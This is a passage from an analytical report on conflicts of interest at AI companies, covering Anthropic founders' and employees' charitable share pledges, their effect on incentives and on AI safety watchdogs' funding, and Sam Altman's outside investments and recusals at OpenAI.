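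The founders' share sales helped reduce their conflicts of interest. They covered only about 1.4% of each founder's shares, but they may have done more than the 80% pledge to ensure that no founder needs the share price to hold up. At the illustrative 30% tax rate used earlier, each founder's $280 million sale leaves $196 million. Spending 3% of that a year would provide almost $6 million, even if Anthropic's shares became worthless. Tangermann (2026), in *Anthropic Founders Are Cashing Out While the Stock Tanks*, thought the sales looked bad but conceded that nobody could determine the founders' motives.

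Need is only one motive, though. A founder might want billions to start another company, influence politics, provide for heirs or stay ahead of rivals in a ranking, and people with these aims can find a use for the fourth billion. The share price is also a public measure of their life's work, and donating shares does not remove that motive to raise it. The pledged shares may also still influence the founders, because a higher share price would mean more money for the causes they support.

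### From a statement to a completed gift

A promise to give can take four forms, each harder to undo than the one before.

1. A statement of intent costs only embarrassment to withdraw. Amodei's essay and the passage in the prospectus are both statements of this kind.
2. A signed pledge adds a named signatory, a standard text and usually an organisation that keeps a list. Amodei and another founder, Jack Clark, have signed the Giving What We Can pledge to donate at least 10% of their income, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* It has no legal force either.
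3. An enforceable promise gives a particular charity the right to sue for the money.
4. A completed transfer leaves nothing to enforce, because the donor no longer owns the shares. Amodei's 4.6 million shares and the stake that Moskovitz and Tuna moved have reached this stage.

In the United States, state contract law determines whether a pledge to a charity is legally binding. A promise to make a gift is usually not binding by itself. Courts generally look for something the charity gave in return, or for steps it took because it was counting on the money.

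The classic case is *Allegheny College v. National Chautauqua County Bank*, which New York's highest court decided in 1927. A donor promised the college $5,000, paid $1,000 and then withdrew her pledge for the rest. The court made her estate pay the balance, reasoning that the college had taken on a duty to maintain a memorial fund in her name when it accepted the first payment. The *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, an influential summary of American contract law, treats charitable pledges as binding even without proof that the charity relied on them. Iowa's supreme court has adopted that rule. Massachusetts's highest court was stricter in 1989, when it refused to enforce a dying man's oral promise of $25,000 to a synagogue that had done little more than include the money in its budget.

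Courts would probably not enforce the founders' pledge under any of these approaches. It names no charity, so nobody has an obvious right to sue, and the prospectus includes a warning that the founders may change their minds. Even so, some charities are spending money in expectation of the boom. Pollard describes how GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor households, secured investment to build up a supply of mobile phones for many more recipients. These preparations resemble the reliance that courts look for, but GiveDirectly could hardly claim to have relied on the pledge, because the founders made no promise to it.

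A founder who wanted to be legally bound could sign an agreement to give a named charity a stated number of shares by a stated date, in return for some promise from the charity. That would take a lawyer a few days, so the founders have chosen to leave the pledge legally weak, though not necessarily for cynical reasons.

### What the lock-up allows

The founders have a better excuse for not completing the gift at once, because their lock-up is the longest of any group's. Canelakes reports that it lasts for 365 days from 18 November 2026 or until Anthropic publishes its results for the third quarter of 2027, whichever comes first. The founders can sell 29% of their holdings about halfway through.

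For an average founder, the 29% released in the spring of 2027 comes to about 69 million shares, just over a third of the roughly 193 million pledged. A founder who gave away all the shares released that spring would have to wait until the autumn to complete the pledge. Lock-up agreements often allow gifts if the recipient accepts the same restrictions. But Pollard reports that many Anthropic employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until the spring, and the founders may face a similar restriction.

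The lock-up began only in November. Amodei's shares were in donor-advised funds by the end of September, so at least one founder could give stock away while the company was still private. The lock-up also does not prevent founders from choosing recipients or writing the pledge into their wills. But because of the lock-up, the founders will decide on perhaps a year's worth of new models while they legally own almost everything they have promised to give.

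### How often wealthy donors follow through

The nearest precedent is the Giving Pledge, which Bill Gates, Melinda French Gates and Warren Buffett launched in 2010. Signatories promise to give most of their wealth to charity, during their lives or in their wills. People discussing Anthropic's founders online often repeat the claim that only 36% of the original signatories who have died kept the pledge.

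The 36% figure comes from *The Giving Pledge at 15*, a 2025 study by the Institute for Policy Studies, a left-leaning research group. The institute looked at the 22 American signatories who had died, 14 of whom had signed in 2010. It divided each person's charitable giving, including bequests, by the sum of that giving and their final net worth. Someone who gave $3 billion and left $5 billion to heirs would score 3 ÷ (3 + 5), or 37.5%, short of the 50% needed to meet the pledge. Eight of the 22, or 36%, reached 50%.

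The count may be slightly too low. The institute reports that eight signatories met the pledge, that the "remaining 13" did not, and that Chuck Feeney gave away his whole $8 billion fortune. Those numbers add up to 22 only if Feeney is not one of the eight, in which case nine people, or 41%, kept their promise. Some estates were also still unsettled. The Giving Pledge called the study misleading, saying it relied on incomplete data and left out important forms of giving.

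The method can also penalise people who give early. Suppose a donor gives away half of a $2 billion stake, and the other half then grows tenfold. If the gift counts at its value on the day it was made, the donor's score is 1 ÷ (1 + 10), or 9%, even though a charity that kept the shares would have $10 billion. The same could happen to Anthropic's founders, whose shares have risen quickly, if anyone scored them this way.

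Twenty-two deaths are weak evidence of what Anthropic's seven founders will do, since the founders have promised a larger fraction of a single asset. Opinions about the founders themselves are fairly favourable. Leif Wenar, a Stanford philosopher and a severe critic of effective altruism, told Transformer that he expects Anthropic's staff mostly to honour their pledges because they seem morally motivated. David Callahan, the editor of *Inside Philanthropy*, expects the same because people with that much money have few other uses for it, but he says that very rich people tend to give little early on because they are busy. Émile Torres, another critic of the movement, warned of "value drift", in which people gradually stop caring about what they once promised. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told Pollard that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe",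 though he sees reasons for AI donors to act with more urgency.

An outsider can turn a guess about follow-through into an estimate of what a founder has at stake. If p is the chance that a founder gives the full 80%, and otherwise gives nothing, then

expected value of shares kept = value of all shares × (1 − 0.8 × p)

If a founder has $20 billion in shares and a 90% chance of following through on the 80% pledge, the expected value of what they keep is $5.6 billion. If the chance is 50%, it is $12 billion. The founder knows this chance better than anyone else, but may not know it well. Callahan's prediction is also less reassuring about the founder's judgement than about the money going to charities, because a founder who gives everything away at 70 has kept the promise but has still made every important decision about AI while owning the shares.

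### Pledges by OpenAI's founders

OpenAI's founders have also made promises, but fewer details are public. UCLA Law's *Anthropic, OpenAI Tax-Exempt IPO Move to Stoke Congress’ Ire* states that founders of both companies have pledged to give large portions of their stock to charity after listing, but does not give names or percentages. Two of OpenAI's co-founders have signed the Giving Pledge, which covers a person's overall wealth. They are Musk, who later left the company, and Sam Altman, its chief executive, who signed in 2024. Fore mentions reports that the investor Peter Thiel urged Musk to abandon the pledge, arguing that Gates would otherwise pass the money to left-wing nonprofits.

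Tax law favours such gifts at either company. According to UCLA Law, donors of listed stock can deduct its full market value from their income and avoid the tax they would have paid on the gain if they had sold it. At a 30% rate, a founder who sells $100 of stock that cost almost nothing keeps $70. A founder who donates it instead can save up to $30 of tax on other income, so the gift can cost as little as $40. The deduction covers only a small part of the Anthropic pledge, because nobody has close to $16 billion of other income to deduct it from. Several members of Congress have objected to the lost revenue, which gives founders some reason not to wait.

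### Whether to make the pledge binding

Some supporters of effective altruism want to press Anthropic's founders to make their pledges legally binding. One suggested that anyone who signs such a pledge should update their will at the same time. Another proposed that the seven founders make a down payment by together selling $1 billion of stock, donating all the proceeds and naming the recipient organisations.

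The founders' intentions are presumably strong now and may weaken later, so the argument for binding themselves now is the one Elster made about Ulysses. They would also lose little control over the company by doing so. Sataua notes that a founder can give away 98% of the shares held at the listing and still help direct the founders' controlling vote.

The main argument for flexibility is that giving money away well is difficult. Kumar Garg, the president of Renaissance Philanthropy, told Pollard that "deploying philanthropic capital is hard", and no one has experience giving away $112 billion from a single company's founders. A contract signed this year with particular charities could look foolish in five years, especially if AI changes the world as much as the founders expect. Some obvious recipients would refuse the money. METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, told Transformer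 that it takes no donations from AI companies or their executives. A founder might also decide that political campaigns matter more than charity, and US charities are not allowed to fund candidates.

Most of these objections concern who should receive the money and when they should spend it, but the conflict of interest depends on who owns the shares in the meantime. A founder could move the full 80% into a donor-advised fund or an independent trust as soon as the lock-up permits, then take years to choose the causes. The founder would no longer be able to use the money for political giving, and charities might wait a long time for it because, as Canelakes points out, donor-advised funds have no annual payout requirement. If the fund sold the shares promptly, the founder would have no personal or charitable reason to care about their price afterwards.

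## Employee share donations and the interest that remains after giving

About half of Anthropic's employees take part in an employee donation programme. They pledge some of their equity to a donor-advised fund, which takes ownership of it, and Anthropic adds up to three shares for each one they give. This greatly benefits charities, but it can give donors a stronger reason to want a high share price than they had before giving.

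### How the programme works

In 2022 Anthropic's job advertisements offered to match donated equity 3-for-1, on up to half of an employee's equity grant. Later advertisements offered a 1-for-1 match on up to a quarter. The terms seem to have changed for people who joined in 2025 or later. Supporters of effective altruism who follow the programme understand that earlier staff who had already pledged kept the 3-for-1 match. Canelakes, citing the plan documents that Anthropic filed with its prospectus, gives the same two ratios and says the higher one applies to longer-serving employees.

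For two employees who each hold $1 million in shares and pledge as much as the match allows, the terms work out as follows.

| | Earlier hire (3-for-1) | Later hire (1-for-1) |
|---|---|---|
| Employee gives | $500,000 | $250,000 |
| Anthropic adds | $1,500,000 | $250,000 |
| Charity receives | $2,000,000 | $500,000 |
| Employee keeps | $500,000 | $750,000 |

Employees originally chose how much to pledge when they joined. Pledged shares must vest before they can go to a donor-advised fund at a provider such as Daffy. Pollard reports that Anthropic makes its match in Class N stock, which carries economic rights but almost no votes. According to Anthropic's prospectus, Class N shares generally convert to Class A when the holder sells them to an unaffiliated buyer. The match therefore reduces other shareholders' economic stake immediately, but their voting power only when the funds sell the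 shares.

The gift becomes irrevocable when the fund takes ownership of the shares, but it is less clear how firmly the programme binds an employee before then. One supporter of effective altruism thought the pledges were binding because the shares had already moved into the funds, but was not sure. Another, who advises donors, guessed in early 2026 that the funds owned only about 1% of what employees had promised them. If that was roughly right, most participants, like the founders, still owned shares they intended to give away.

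Under US tax law, donors can deduct shares they have transferred but not shares they have only pledged. The deduction for shares held longer than a year can cover up to 30% of the donor's income each year, and the donor can carry the excess forward for five more years. Someone with an income of $400,000 who gives away $500,000 in shares could deduct up to $120,000 a year and would use up the deduction in the fifth year. At a 30% tax rate, the deduction would save them $150,000 in tax.

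Canelakes cites an estimate by the news site TechCrunch that employees have pledged about $23 billion in stock, which the company would match with about $53 billion, at a price of $95 a share. These figures imply that roughly two-thirds of the pledged stock qualifies for the 3-for-1 match. Anthropic has about 5,300 employees, so if half of them take part, the average participant has pledged nearly $9 million and will direct about $29 million including the match. A few early hires probably account for much of the total.

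Other shareholders pay for the match. Weinberg's *Anthropic’s Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* points to the large non-cash expense in the figures Anthropic showed prospective investors. The expense is non-cash because the company gives new shares, which reduces the part of the company that each existing share represents. At $95 a share, $53 billion is about 560 million shares, or around 3% of Anthropic. An investor with $10 million in stock gives up about $300,000 to causes that Anthropic's employees choose, although anyone who bought in the offering could have read about the programme first and paid less for the shares.

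When Anthropic matches an employee's share donation, that employee bears almost none of the match's cost. With Anthropic worth $1.5 trillion, an early hire who keeps $500,000 in stock and whose donation receives a $1.5 million match loses about 50 cents through dilution.

### The donor's interest in the price

Suppose the earlier hire in the table donates half her shares to her fund and receives the match. Before the gift, a 10% fall in the share price would have cost her $100,000. Afterward, the same fall would cost her $50,000 and her fund $200,000. She may worry more or less about the share price than before, depending on how much she cares about the fund's money.

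Let α be the value she puts on a charitable dollar relative to a dollar of her own. At α = 0 she is indifferent to charity, and at α = 1 she would as soon see the fund gain a dollar as gain one herself. If her interest in the price was 1 before the gift, it is now

0.5 + 2α

because she keeps half of the original shares and directs twice the original amount. Her interest has risen if α is greater than 0.25. For a donor who gives away a fraction g of their shares and receives m extra shares for each one,

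interest after the gift = (1 − g) + α × g × (1 + m)

The remaining interest exceeds 1 whenever α is greater than 1 ÷ (1 + m). For a given α, the match determines whether the interest rises or falls, and the size of the gift affects how far it moves. For an unmatched gift of 80%, the fraction the founders have promised, the interest is 0.2 + 0.8α, which is below 1 unless the donor values a charitable dollar at least as much as their own.

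| Value of a charitable dollar (α) | Half given, 3-for-1 match | Quarter given, 1-for-1 match | 80% given, no match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.20 |
| 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.28 |
| 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 1.50 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.00 |

An early employee with $1 million in stock who cares half as much about charity's money as about her own would therefore have the incentives of someone with $1.5 million in stock after joining the programme. Tax lowers the threshold further, because she would have paid tax on selling her own shares and the fund pays none. At a 30% rate, her interest goes from 0.7 to 0.35 + 2α, which is an increase if α, the weight she gives charity's money relative to her own, is above 0.175.

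These figures assume that the fund keeps the shares and that the donor had no earlier plan to give. If she had always meant to donate half of her shares, she already had a charitable interest in that half. Her total interest would start at 0.5 + 0.5α, and the gift itself would not change it. The match would then add 1.5α, so with α at 0.5 her total interest would double, from 0.75 to 1.5.

The formula also treats α as fixed, but it probably falls as the share price rises. A higher price enriches every Anthropic donor at once, and if they favor the same charities, the best projects may already have all the money they can use. The next dollar in the fund then does less good, so the donor has less reason to want it.

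Employees also choose whether to take part. Leaving tax aside, giving up a dollar of stock makes sense for the earlier hire only if she values the four dollars that reach charity more than the one she loses, which means that α is above 0.25. Above that same threshold, donating strengthens her interest in the share price. So in this model, everyone who joins purely for the sake of the recipients ends up with a stronger interest in the share price than before.

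Tax relief and matching weaken the connection between choosing to give and keeping an interest in the share price. Under the most favourable tax treatment, giving away $100 of stock costs the donor about $40, and with a 3-for-1 match the charity receives $400, so each charitable dollar costs the donor 10 cents. Someone who values a charitable dollar at 12 cents of their own money (α = 0.12) would find that attractive and would still have a weaker interest in the share price afterwards. People also give because they feel they ought to, or because their colleagues do. Donors who give from duty may not care much whether the fund ends up with $2 million or $3 million, so the gift reduces their exposure to the share price.

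### Selling the donated shares

The charitable interest lasts only as long as the fund keeps the stock. If the fund sells everything and buys a broad mix of investments, the 2α term disappears and the early employee's interest drops to 0.5, half its starting level. A partial sale may not bring her interest below that starting level. With α at 0.5, the fund would have to sell more than half of its shares to do so.

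Many providers of donor-advised funds sell donated stock soon after they receive it, but they mostly could not sell Anthropic stock while the company was private. In a tender offer in early 2026, staff reportedly sold about $5 billion of their own stock, up to $10 million each, while the rules capped sales by all their donor-advised funds combined at $250 million. The contracts also barred holders from borrowing against their shares, another way to raise money for charity early. The company thus made it much easier for employees to reduce their personal interest in the share price than their charitable interest in it.

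Since the listing, the main obstacle to selling has been the lock-up, which lasts up to 180 days for most holders. The funds can presumably sell after that, but some donors may not want them to. Before the listing, the donor adviser who estimated how much the funds owned also guessed that Anthropic's value would grow by about 80% a year. Donors who expect similar growth will be slow to recommend selling, and Anthropic's staff are more likely than most people to expect it.

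Some philanthropists have a more principled reason to wait, known as mission hedging. A donor who worries about AI may want to own AI shares because they would gain value if AI companies boom, which is when safety work would most need money. This can be sensible for an outsider with no influence over the company, but an employee who helps decide when a model is safe enough to release would be hedging against an outcome they can make more likely.

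Daffy's chief executive, Adam Nash, told Pollard that he expects people who work in AI to give faster than earlier generations of donors because they can already see AI's effects. To give quickly, donors must first sell their shares or give them to a charity that sells them, so faster giving would also end their conflict of interest sooner.

### Whether charitable motives bias people less

A donor might accept the arithmetic but deny that it matters. Wanting money for malaria nets seems different from wanting a bigger house, and people who give away half of their equity are probably not the ones most inclined to slant a safety report. Money meant for charity may also cause less anxiety, since an employee with a mortgage and no savings could panic when the share price falls, but few people would feel that way about the balance of a charitable fund.

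Gneezy and colleagues found that advisers stay biased as long as they have some justification. This gives a reason for doubt, because a charitable purpose is an unusually good justification. An employee who would be ashamed to favour an early release for their own financial gain may think with some pride about the lives that a higher share price would save. The charitable interest might then bias the donor less per dollar than a personal one, but be harder to notice and resist.

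The formula can include this doubt. If a charitable want biases judgement only half as much as a personal want of the same strength, α counts for half, and the early employee's gift increases the bias only when α exceeds 0.5. If it biases judgement only a fifth as much, α must exceed 1.25. A reader's view of the match therefore depends heavily on this ratio, which no experiment has measured for AI company staff.

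The donor's remaining interest also depends on the cause they want to fund. A donor to global health can give more if Anthropic's share price rises, whatever the company did to raise it. If the donor wants to make AI safer, a reckless release works against that goal, and the extra money makes up for this only if it reduces the danger by more than the release increased it. That should make the donor judge such a release more carefully. In practice, the donor could count the money but would have to rely on opinion to judge the added danger, so a hopeful person could easily get the comparison wrong.

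Some donors might go further and fund efforts to restrain Anthropic itself. Donor-advised funds are poorly suited to this because they give mainly to charities, which can do only limited lobbying under US law. Groups that campaign full time for new laws usually need other money, and Anthropic has supplied some of it directly. Canelakes notes that the company gave $40 million this year to Public First Action, a bipartisan group that advocates AI safeguards. Such a group may press for real limits on AI developers, but it also has a reason to prefer limits that its donor would accept.

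### The company's own fund

In October, Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) announced the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, a charitable fund to which the company itself would contribute 5% of its shares if stockholders approve. The prospectus puts the contribution at 846.8 million shares, worth about $70 billion at the offer price. Olson (2026), in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, expects the listings of Anthropic and OpenAI to create the world's largest charitable organisations.

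Anthropic's board may add another 2% of the company to the fund for every 50% rise in value above a baseline, which is reportedly the offer price of $83. The first increase would then come at about $124.50 a share. At that price the fund's original shares would be worth $105 billion and the added 2% would bring the total to roughly $150 billion, so a 50% rise in the share price would more than double the money for the public.

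This gives anyone who values what the fund might do a stronger interest in a rising price, but some price rises matter much more than others. A rise from $100 to $101 adds less than $1 billion to the fund, while the rise that takes the price past $124.50 could add more than $40 billion. The board members, who oversee the people who decide when to release models, have discretion over whether to make the increase, so they would also be deciding how much of the other shareholders' money to commit.

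The fund differs from an employee's donation because it is a limited liability company that Anthropic owns entirely, so no independent charity has taken possession of the shares. Anthropic says this structure lets it switch between kinds of giving, such as large donations to nonprofits and direct payments to particular groups of people. It gives AI's effect on jobs as an example of a problem the fund could address. None of the shares will pay for lobbying or political donations. The company has not set a timetable for spending the money, and says it will publish more about the fund's governance.

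A typical employee probably puts a lower α on this money than on their own donor-advised fund, because someone else will choose the causes. The effect on the public could be larger. If the fund eventually sends payments to displaced workers, or supports a large number of nonprofits, many people outside the company will depend on Anthropic's share price and may be less eager to support a law that slows the company down.

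### When the recipients are supposed to be watchdogs

Charities that receive Anthropic shares, or money from selling them, acquire an interest of their own. They have more to spend when the share price is high, and they may lose support if they offend the donors. This hardly matters for a group that hands out malaria nets, but it does matter for AI safety groups that test Anthropic's models, judge its safety policies or campaign for laws that would bind it.

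Supporters of effective altruism have debated the problem at length on their online forum. *EA as a Moloch nobody chose*, an essay there, considers what happens when an AI company's workforce becomes the primary funder of the organisations meant to oversee that company. The title refers to an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander about competitive traps, in which people respond sensibly to their own incentives but together produce a result none of them wanted. On that picture, the director of a group funded by Anthropic employees might soften a report about the company without anyone there threatening the group.

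The donors' opinions may have a larger effect than any fear of offending them. *Possible Anthropic billionaires*, a discussion thread on the same forum, predicts that donors from Anthropic will probably be pro-Anthropic, and asks how to keep funders who share an opinion from distorting what the whole community believes. It also cites the example of 2022, when donors connected to the cryptocurrency exchange FTX brought in a lot of money very quickly, which many people think did some harm to the movement's culture.

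Donors who favour Anthropic can change a field through what they fund, even if they change no one's mind. They give to projects that seem sensible to them, and most people who work at an AI developer think that careful companies should build advanced AI. Groups that want to halt its development will then receive less money, hire fewer people and publish less. One critic on the forum expected the donations to fund technical researchers who work inside or alongside AI companies, while people who consider Anthropic as reckless as its competitors lose their place in the debate. The writer to whom the critic was replying also expected most of the money to go to technical research and agreed that political advocacy was neglected, but still thought the research worth doing and proposed that other donors move their own money from research to advocacy.

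Groups may also change their behaviour before they receive any money. *Incoming money integrity and collective action problems*, another forum post, warns that organisations competing for Anthropic employees' attention could become dishonest or disingenuous to raise more. It argues that grantees in the movement have been unusually frank with their funders, and that this trust could end if many groups pitch directly to newly rich employees, even though each group would be better off if all of them held back.

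Several points weigh against this concern. About 2,650 people in the donation programme make their recommendations separately, so a group that angers one of them can approach the rest. Many joined Anthropic because they were worried about AI, and some may be glad to pay for scrutiny of their employer. Coxon's resignation shows that the staff do not all think alike. A watchdog that takes the money and criticises a little too gently may also do more good than one that refuses it and closes.

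Warnings that the donations will soften criticism are mostly predictions, since most of the money has not reached any charity yet. They will be hard to check later, because the clearest evidence would be that a critical report was never written.

### Outside donors who own Anthropic shares

A safety group that takes no donations from Anthropic's employees may still depend on the company's share price through its other funders. Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder who has funded AI safety work for many years, led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021. Moskovitz and Tuna's Coefficient Giving has directed more than $8 billion since 2014 to causes that include AI safety, global health and animal welfare.

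Moskovitz and Tuna have not publicly named the nonprofit that received their Anthropic stake, but it presumably gained the interest they gave up. One forum commenter similarly said that the gift solved the couple's own conflict but might have created one for the recipient. In the formula, their kept share fell to zero, but the charitable term remains for as long as the nonprofit holds the stock and the couple care about what it funds.

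Before the listing, the donor adviser roughly estimated that Anthropic shares made up a large majority of all the wealth available to longtermist causes, meaning those chiefly concerned with humanity's far future. The adviser thought this was too much to have in one company and wanted the community to diversify, mainly for financial reasons. Diversifying would also make the community's judgement more independent. If a field holds most of its wealth in one developer's shares, a finding that the developer's models are dangerous could reduce the budgets of the researchers who made it and of everyone they might ask to review it.

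### Safeguards for recipients

The simplest protection is to refuse the money, as METR does with donations from AI companies and their executives. Refusal works well for a few organisations whose value depends on outsiders trusting their verdicts. It would be expensive if every organisation did it, and METR can afford it only because other donors exist.

As a compromise, a watchdog can limit the share of its funding that comes from people with a large stake in an AI company. Suppose a watchdog has a budget of $5 million and takes $3 million of it from people who work at Anthropic. If half of those donors left after a critical report, the group would lose $1.5 million, or 30% of its budget, and would probably have to lay off staff. With a 20% limit, it would lose $500,000. Nonprofits often limit how much each donor can give, but that would not help here, because a hundred employees could each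 give 0.6% of the budget without exceeding the limit. The limit has to apply to the combined donations of everyone with a large stake in the company.

A group cannot always count the gifts it receives from a developer's employees, because donor-advised funds let donors give anonymously. Anonymity protects the group's judgement, since the group can hardly flatter a donor it cannot identify. But the group also cannot enforce a limit on gifts it cannot trace, and the public cannot see that a limit is needed. The protection is weaker if the group can work out who gave, and a gift of $2 million may not stay anonymous for long in a small field where employees and researchers know one another.

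A limit of 20% also requires four dollars from elsewhere for each dollar from Anthropic's donors. If the estimate that Anthropic shares make up most of the available wealth is even roughly correct, the field as a whole could not raise that much. The practical answer may be for Anthropic's donors to fund global health, animal welfare and technical research while donors without AI shares fund the groups that evaluate and criticise the companies. The forum writer proposed something similar when urging individual donors to switch to advocacy.

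Donors can take some steps themselves to limit their influence over recipients. They can make multi-year grants that are paid in full at the start, which leaves them little to withdraw before renewal if a recipient publishes something unwelcome. They can also let an independent grantmaker choose the recipients, which stops groups from tailoring their work to please a particular employee. Neither step removes the exposure to Anthropic's share price while the money is still in stock. To remove that exposure, the fund has to sell the shares before it promises the grants. A donor who recommends an early sale also weakens their own charitable interest in the share price.

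## Declining equity: Sam Altman at OpenAI

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, never took shares in the company directly, so unlike Anthropic's founders and staff, he has none to sell, donate or lose. But he owns stakes worth more than $2 billion in other companies that have done business with OpenAI. He now calls turning down OpenAI equity a mistake.

### From "enough money" to regret

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit, so at first it had no shares to offer. Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026) reports Altman's testimony that he gave the nonprofit $3.75 million when it started. He also gave early employees "a multiple of that" in equity interests he held, presumably in other companies. In 2019 OpenAI set up a for-profit subsidiary to raise money from investors, and its staff could then receive a financial stake, but Altman didn't take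 one.

Altman has explained his lack of equity in OpenAI partly by a rule that most of its directors must hold no stake, and partly by his own wealth. Robison (2023), in *Sam Altman says he doesn't need equity in $27 billion OpenAI*, reported that Altman felt he already had "enough money" and that other "selfish" benefits motivated him. The rule is meant to protect directors' judgement, but having enough money is a weaker safeguard because a rich person can still want more.

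In May 2023, Altman testified before a US Senate subcommittee considering how to regulate AI. When Senator John Kennedy asked him about his pay, he replied that he earned only enough for health insurance and had no equity in OpenAI. "I'm doing this because I love it," he added, according to Fox News.

Altman did not mention that he had an indirect interest in OpenAI through Y Combinator, a start-up incubator he used to run. OpenAI has described this as a small investment that a Y Combinator fund made before Altman worked at OpenAI full-time. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who was a witness at the same hearing (Hendrix 2023, *Transcript*), later criticised Altman for leaving it out. The omission mattered because senators were deciding how far to trust his advice on regulating his own industry.

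In September 2024, journalists reported that OpenAI was discussing giving Altman a stake of about 7% as part of a plan to become a more conventional company. A 7% stake would have been worth $10.5 billion at the $150 billion valuation OpenAI was then seeking. Altman told staff that talk of a giant stake was untrue. Bret Taylor, the chairman, said the board had discussed whether giving Altman equity would be good for the company, but had not discussed figures or made a decision.

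OpenAI completed its restructuring in October 2025. It gave investors and staff ordinary shares in place of stakes with capped returns, and left a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, in charge. Altman again received no shares. If he had received 7% and kept all of it, his stake would have been worth almost $60 billion at the $850 billion valuation that journalists were using by May 2026.

That month, Altman confirmed the Y Combinator interest under oath while defending a lawsuit by Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder who now runs a competitor. He discussed his choice again in a *Vanity Fair* interview published in October. *Sam Altman says OpenAI will put its mission before its share price* (Dina, 2026) reports that he called the Y Combinator interest a "tiny, tiny sliver of exposure" and said that going without equity had been a "big trust-destroying thing". He said that most people do not think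 about money the way he does and that he wished he had taken the stock.

The interviewer asked whether Altman did the job for power instead. Altman said that this "would be closer to true", then said he wanted to have the most interesting and impactful job in the world and to leave a mark. Thompson counts advancement and recognition as secondary interests, so by Altman's own account he still had strong secondary interests after declining equity. Someone who wants to leave a mark through AI may find it hard to stop building it, whether or not he owns shares.

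### The holdings he kept

Even a very small share of OpenAI can be worth millions of dollars. Altman has not given a figure, but 0.001% of a company worth $850 billion is $8.5 million, close to the $10 million holding of the employee in the earlier examples.

His other investments are much larger. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, showed the court a list of nine companies that Altman had invested in and that had done business with OpenAI, with values for the end of 2025. The table combines figures from Reuters' *OpenAI chief Altman has over $2 billion stake in companies* (2026) and from GeekWire, which covers technology companies in the Seattle area, where Helion is based.

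| Company | Business | Altman's stake | Dealings with OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helion | Nuclear fusion | About $1.65 billion | Agreements in 2024 and March 2026, the first on future power |
| Stripe | Financial software | $633 million | Has a deal with OpenAI |
| Retro Biosciences | Anti-ageing drugs | $258 million | Has a deal with OpenAI |
| Cerebras | AI chips | $3.2 million | $10 billion computing deal |
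| Reddit | Online discussion | Sold by the end of 2025; over $600 million when it listed in 2024 | $200 million data deal in 2024 |

The size of a deal is a poor guide to the size of the conflict of interest. If the $10 billion contract doubled the value of Cerebras, Altman would gain $3.2 million, less than a thousandth of his fortune, which Forbes estimates at $4 billion. The Reddit deal was a fiftieth of the size, but Reddit's share price rose by about 10% the day after the companies announced it, adding about $60 million to the value of Altman's $600 million holding.

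Altman's most important holding is his stake of roughly a third in Helion, which private investors have valued at $5.4 billion although it has no revenue. A letter to Altman from the US House Oversight Committee (2026) cites press reports that he proposed that OpenAI invest roughly $500 million in Helion at a valuation of about $35 billion. At that valuation, his stake would have been worth over $10 billion on paper, more than six times its previous value. He could not have sold the whole stake at that price, but few decisions at OpenAI could have increased his personal wealth as much.

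These stakes also give Altman a financial interest in how fast the AI industry grows, because data centres need electricity and Helion has agreed to supply Microsoft from 2028. The connection is loose, since Helion's value depends mainly on whether fusion can produce power commercially, which no company has yet shown. But if a long pause in AI development reduced Helion's value by 10%, Altman would lose about $165 million before tax, well over ten times what the employee with $10 million in shares would lose if their company failed completely.

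### What recusal covered

Altman's main answer is that he recused himself from decisions in which he had a personal interest. Asked in court what this involved, he said it covered "the decision to proceed and the final approval of terms". He was recused "on both sides" of the 2024 Helion agreement and did not sign it. He pointed out that OpenAI has never bought or received any power from Helion, and that the agreement only gave it the opportunity to do so later. He knew of the second agreement, in March 2026, but did not know its details.

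A Helion spokesperson told GeekWire that Altman had recused himself from the potential deal with OpenAI and had left Helion's board in March so that the companies could explore future partnerships.

Recusal of this kind starts late in the process. Altman testified that he asked OpenAI's board in late 2022 to explore working with Helion, and that he vouched for it as a good deal. By the time he recused himself, the directors had heard a recommendation from their chief executive, who chaired Helion's board and was one of its largest investors. He may well have been right about Helion, but the experiments on disclosure give some reason to doubt that the directors could fully discount his advice.

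According to the House letter, some OpenAI employees reportedly avoided an internal chat channel about the proposed Helion investment because they worried that their comments might end up in court. If so, the board may have received less criticism of the deal than employees could have offered.

Altman took part in the Reddit negotiations. He said the deal came out of mediation that followed a legal threat. By his account, OpenAI's directors wanted him involved because he knew more about the matter than anyone else. Other people were present, and the board approved the final terms. Altman called the arrangement a "well-discussed standard corporate recusal", while Molo called it an "obvious conflict". Board approval is a check on a bad contract, but a negotiator can give up better terms before the board sees the final ones.

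Recusal is even harder when the conflict concerns strategy. Altman acknowledged that he spends "a huge percentage" of his time at OpenAI securing energy and computing power, and until March he did so while chairing an energy company. Although he can recuse himself from a board vote on a Helion contract, he can hardly recuse himself from deciding how much electricity OpenAI will need.

New overlaps also keep appearing. GeekWire cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that in summer 2025 Altman approached Stoke Space, a rocket maker he invests in through his family office, about working with OpenAI on data centres in space. Selling his largest related holdings would address more of these cases than any list of recusals, although he might have trouble finding a buyer for his one-third stake in a fusion company.

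### The inquiries and the lawsuit

James Comer, the Republican chairman of the House committee, wrote to Altman on 8 May 2026. Comer is investigating whether executives use money from nonprofits to inflate the value of companies in which they hold an interest. In the letter, he cited reports that OpenAI's earlier board, which dismissed Altman in November 2023, knew little about his investments, and that the later board set up an audit committee to review conflicts. He asked for OpenAI's conflict-of-interest policies since 2015 and a briefing on the audit committee by 22 May.

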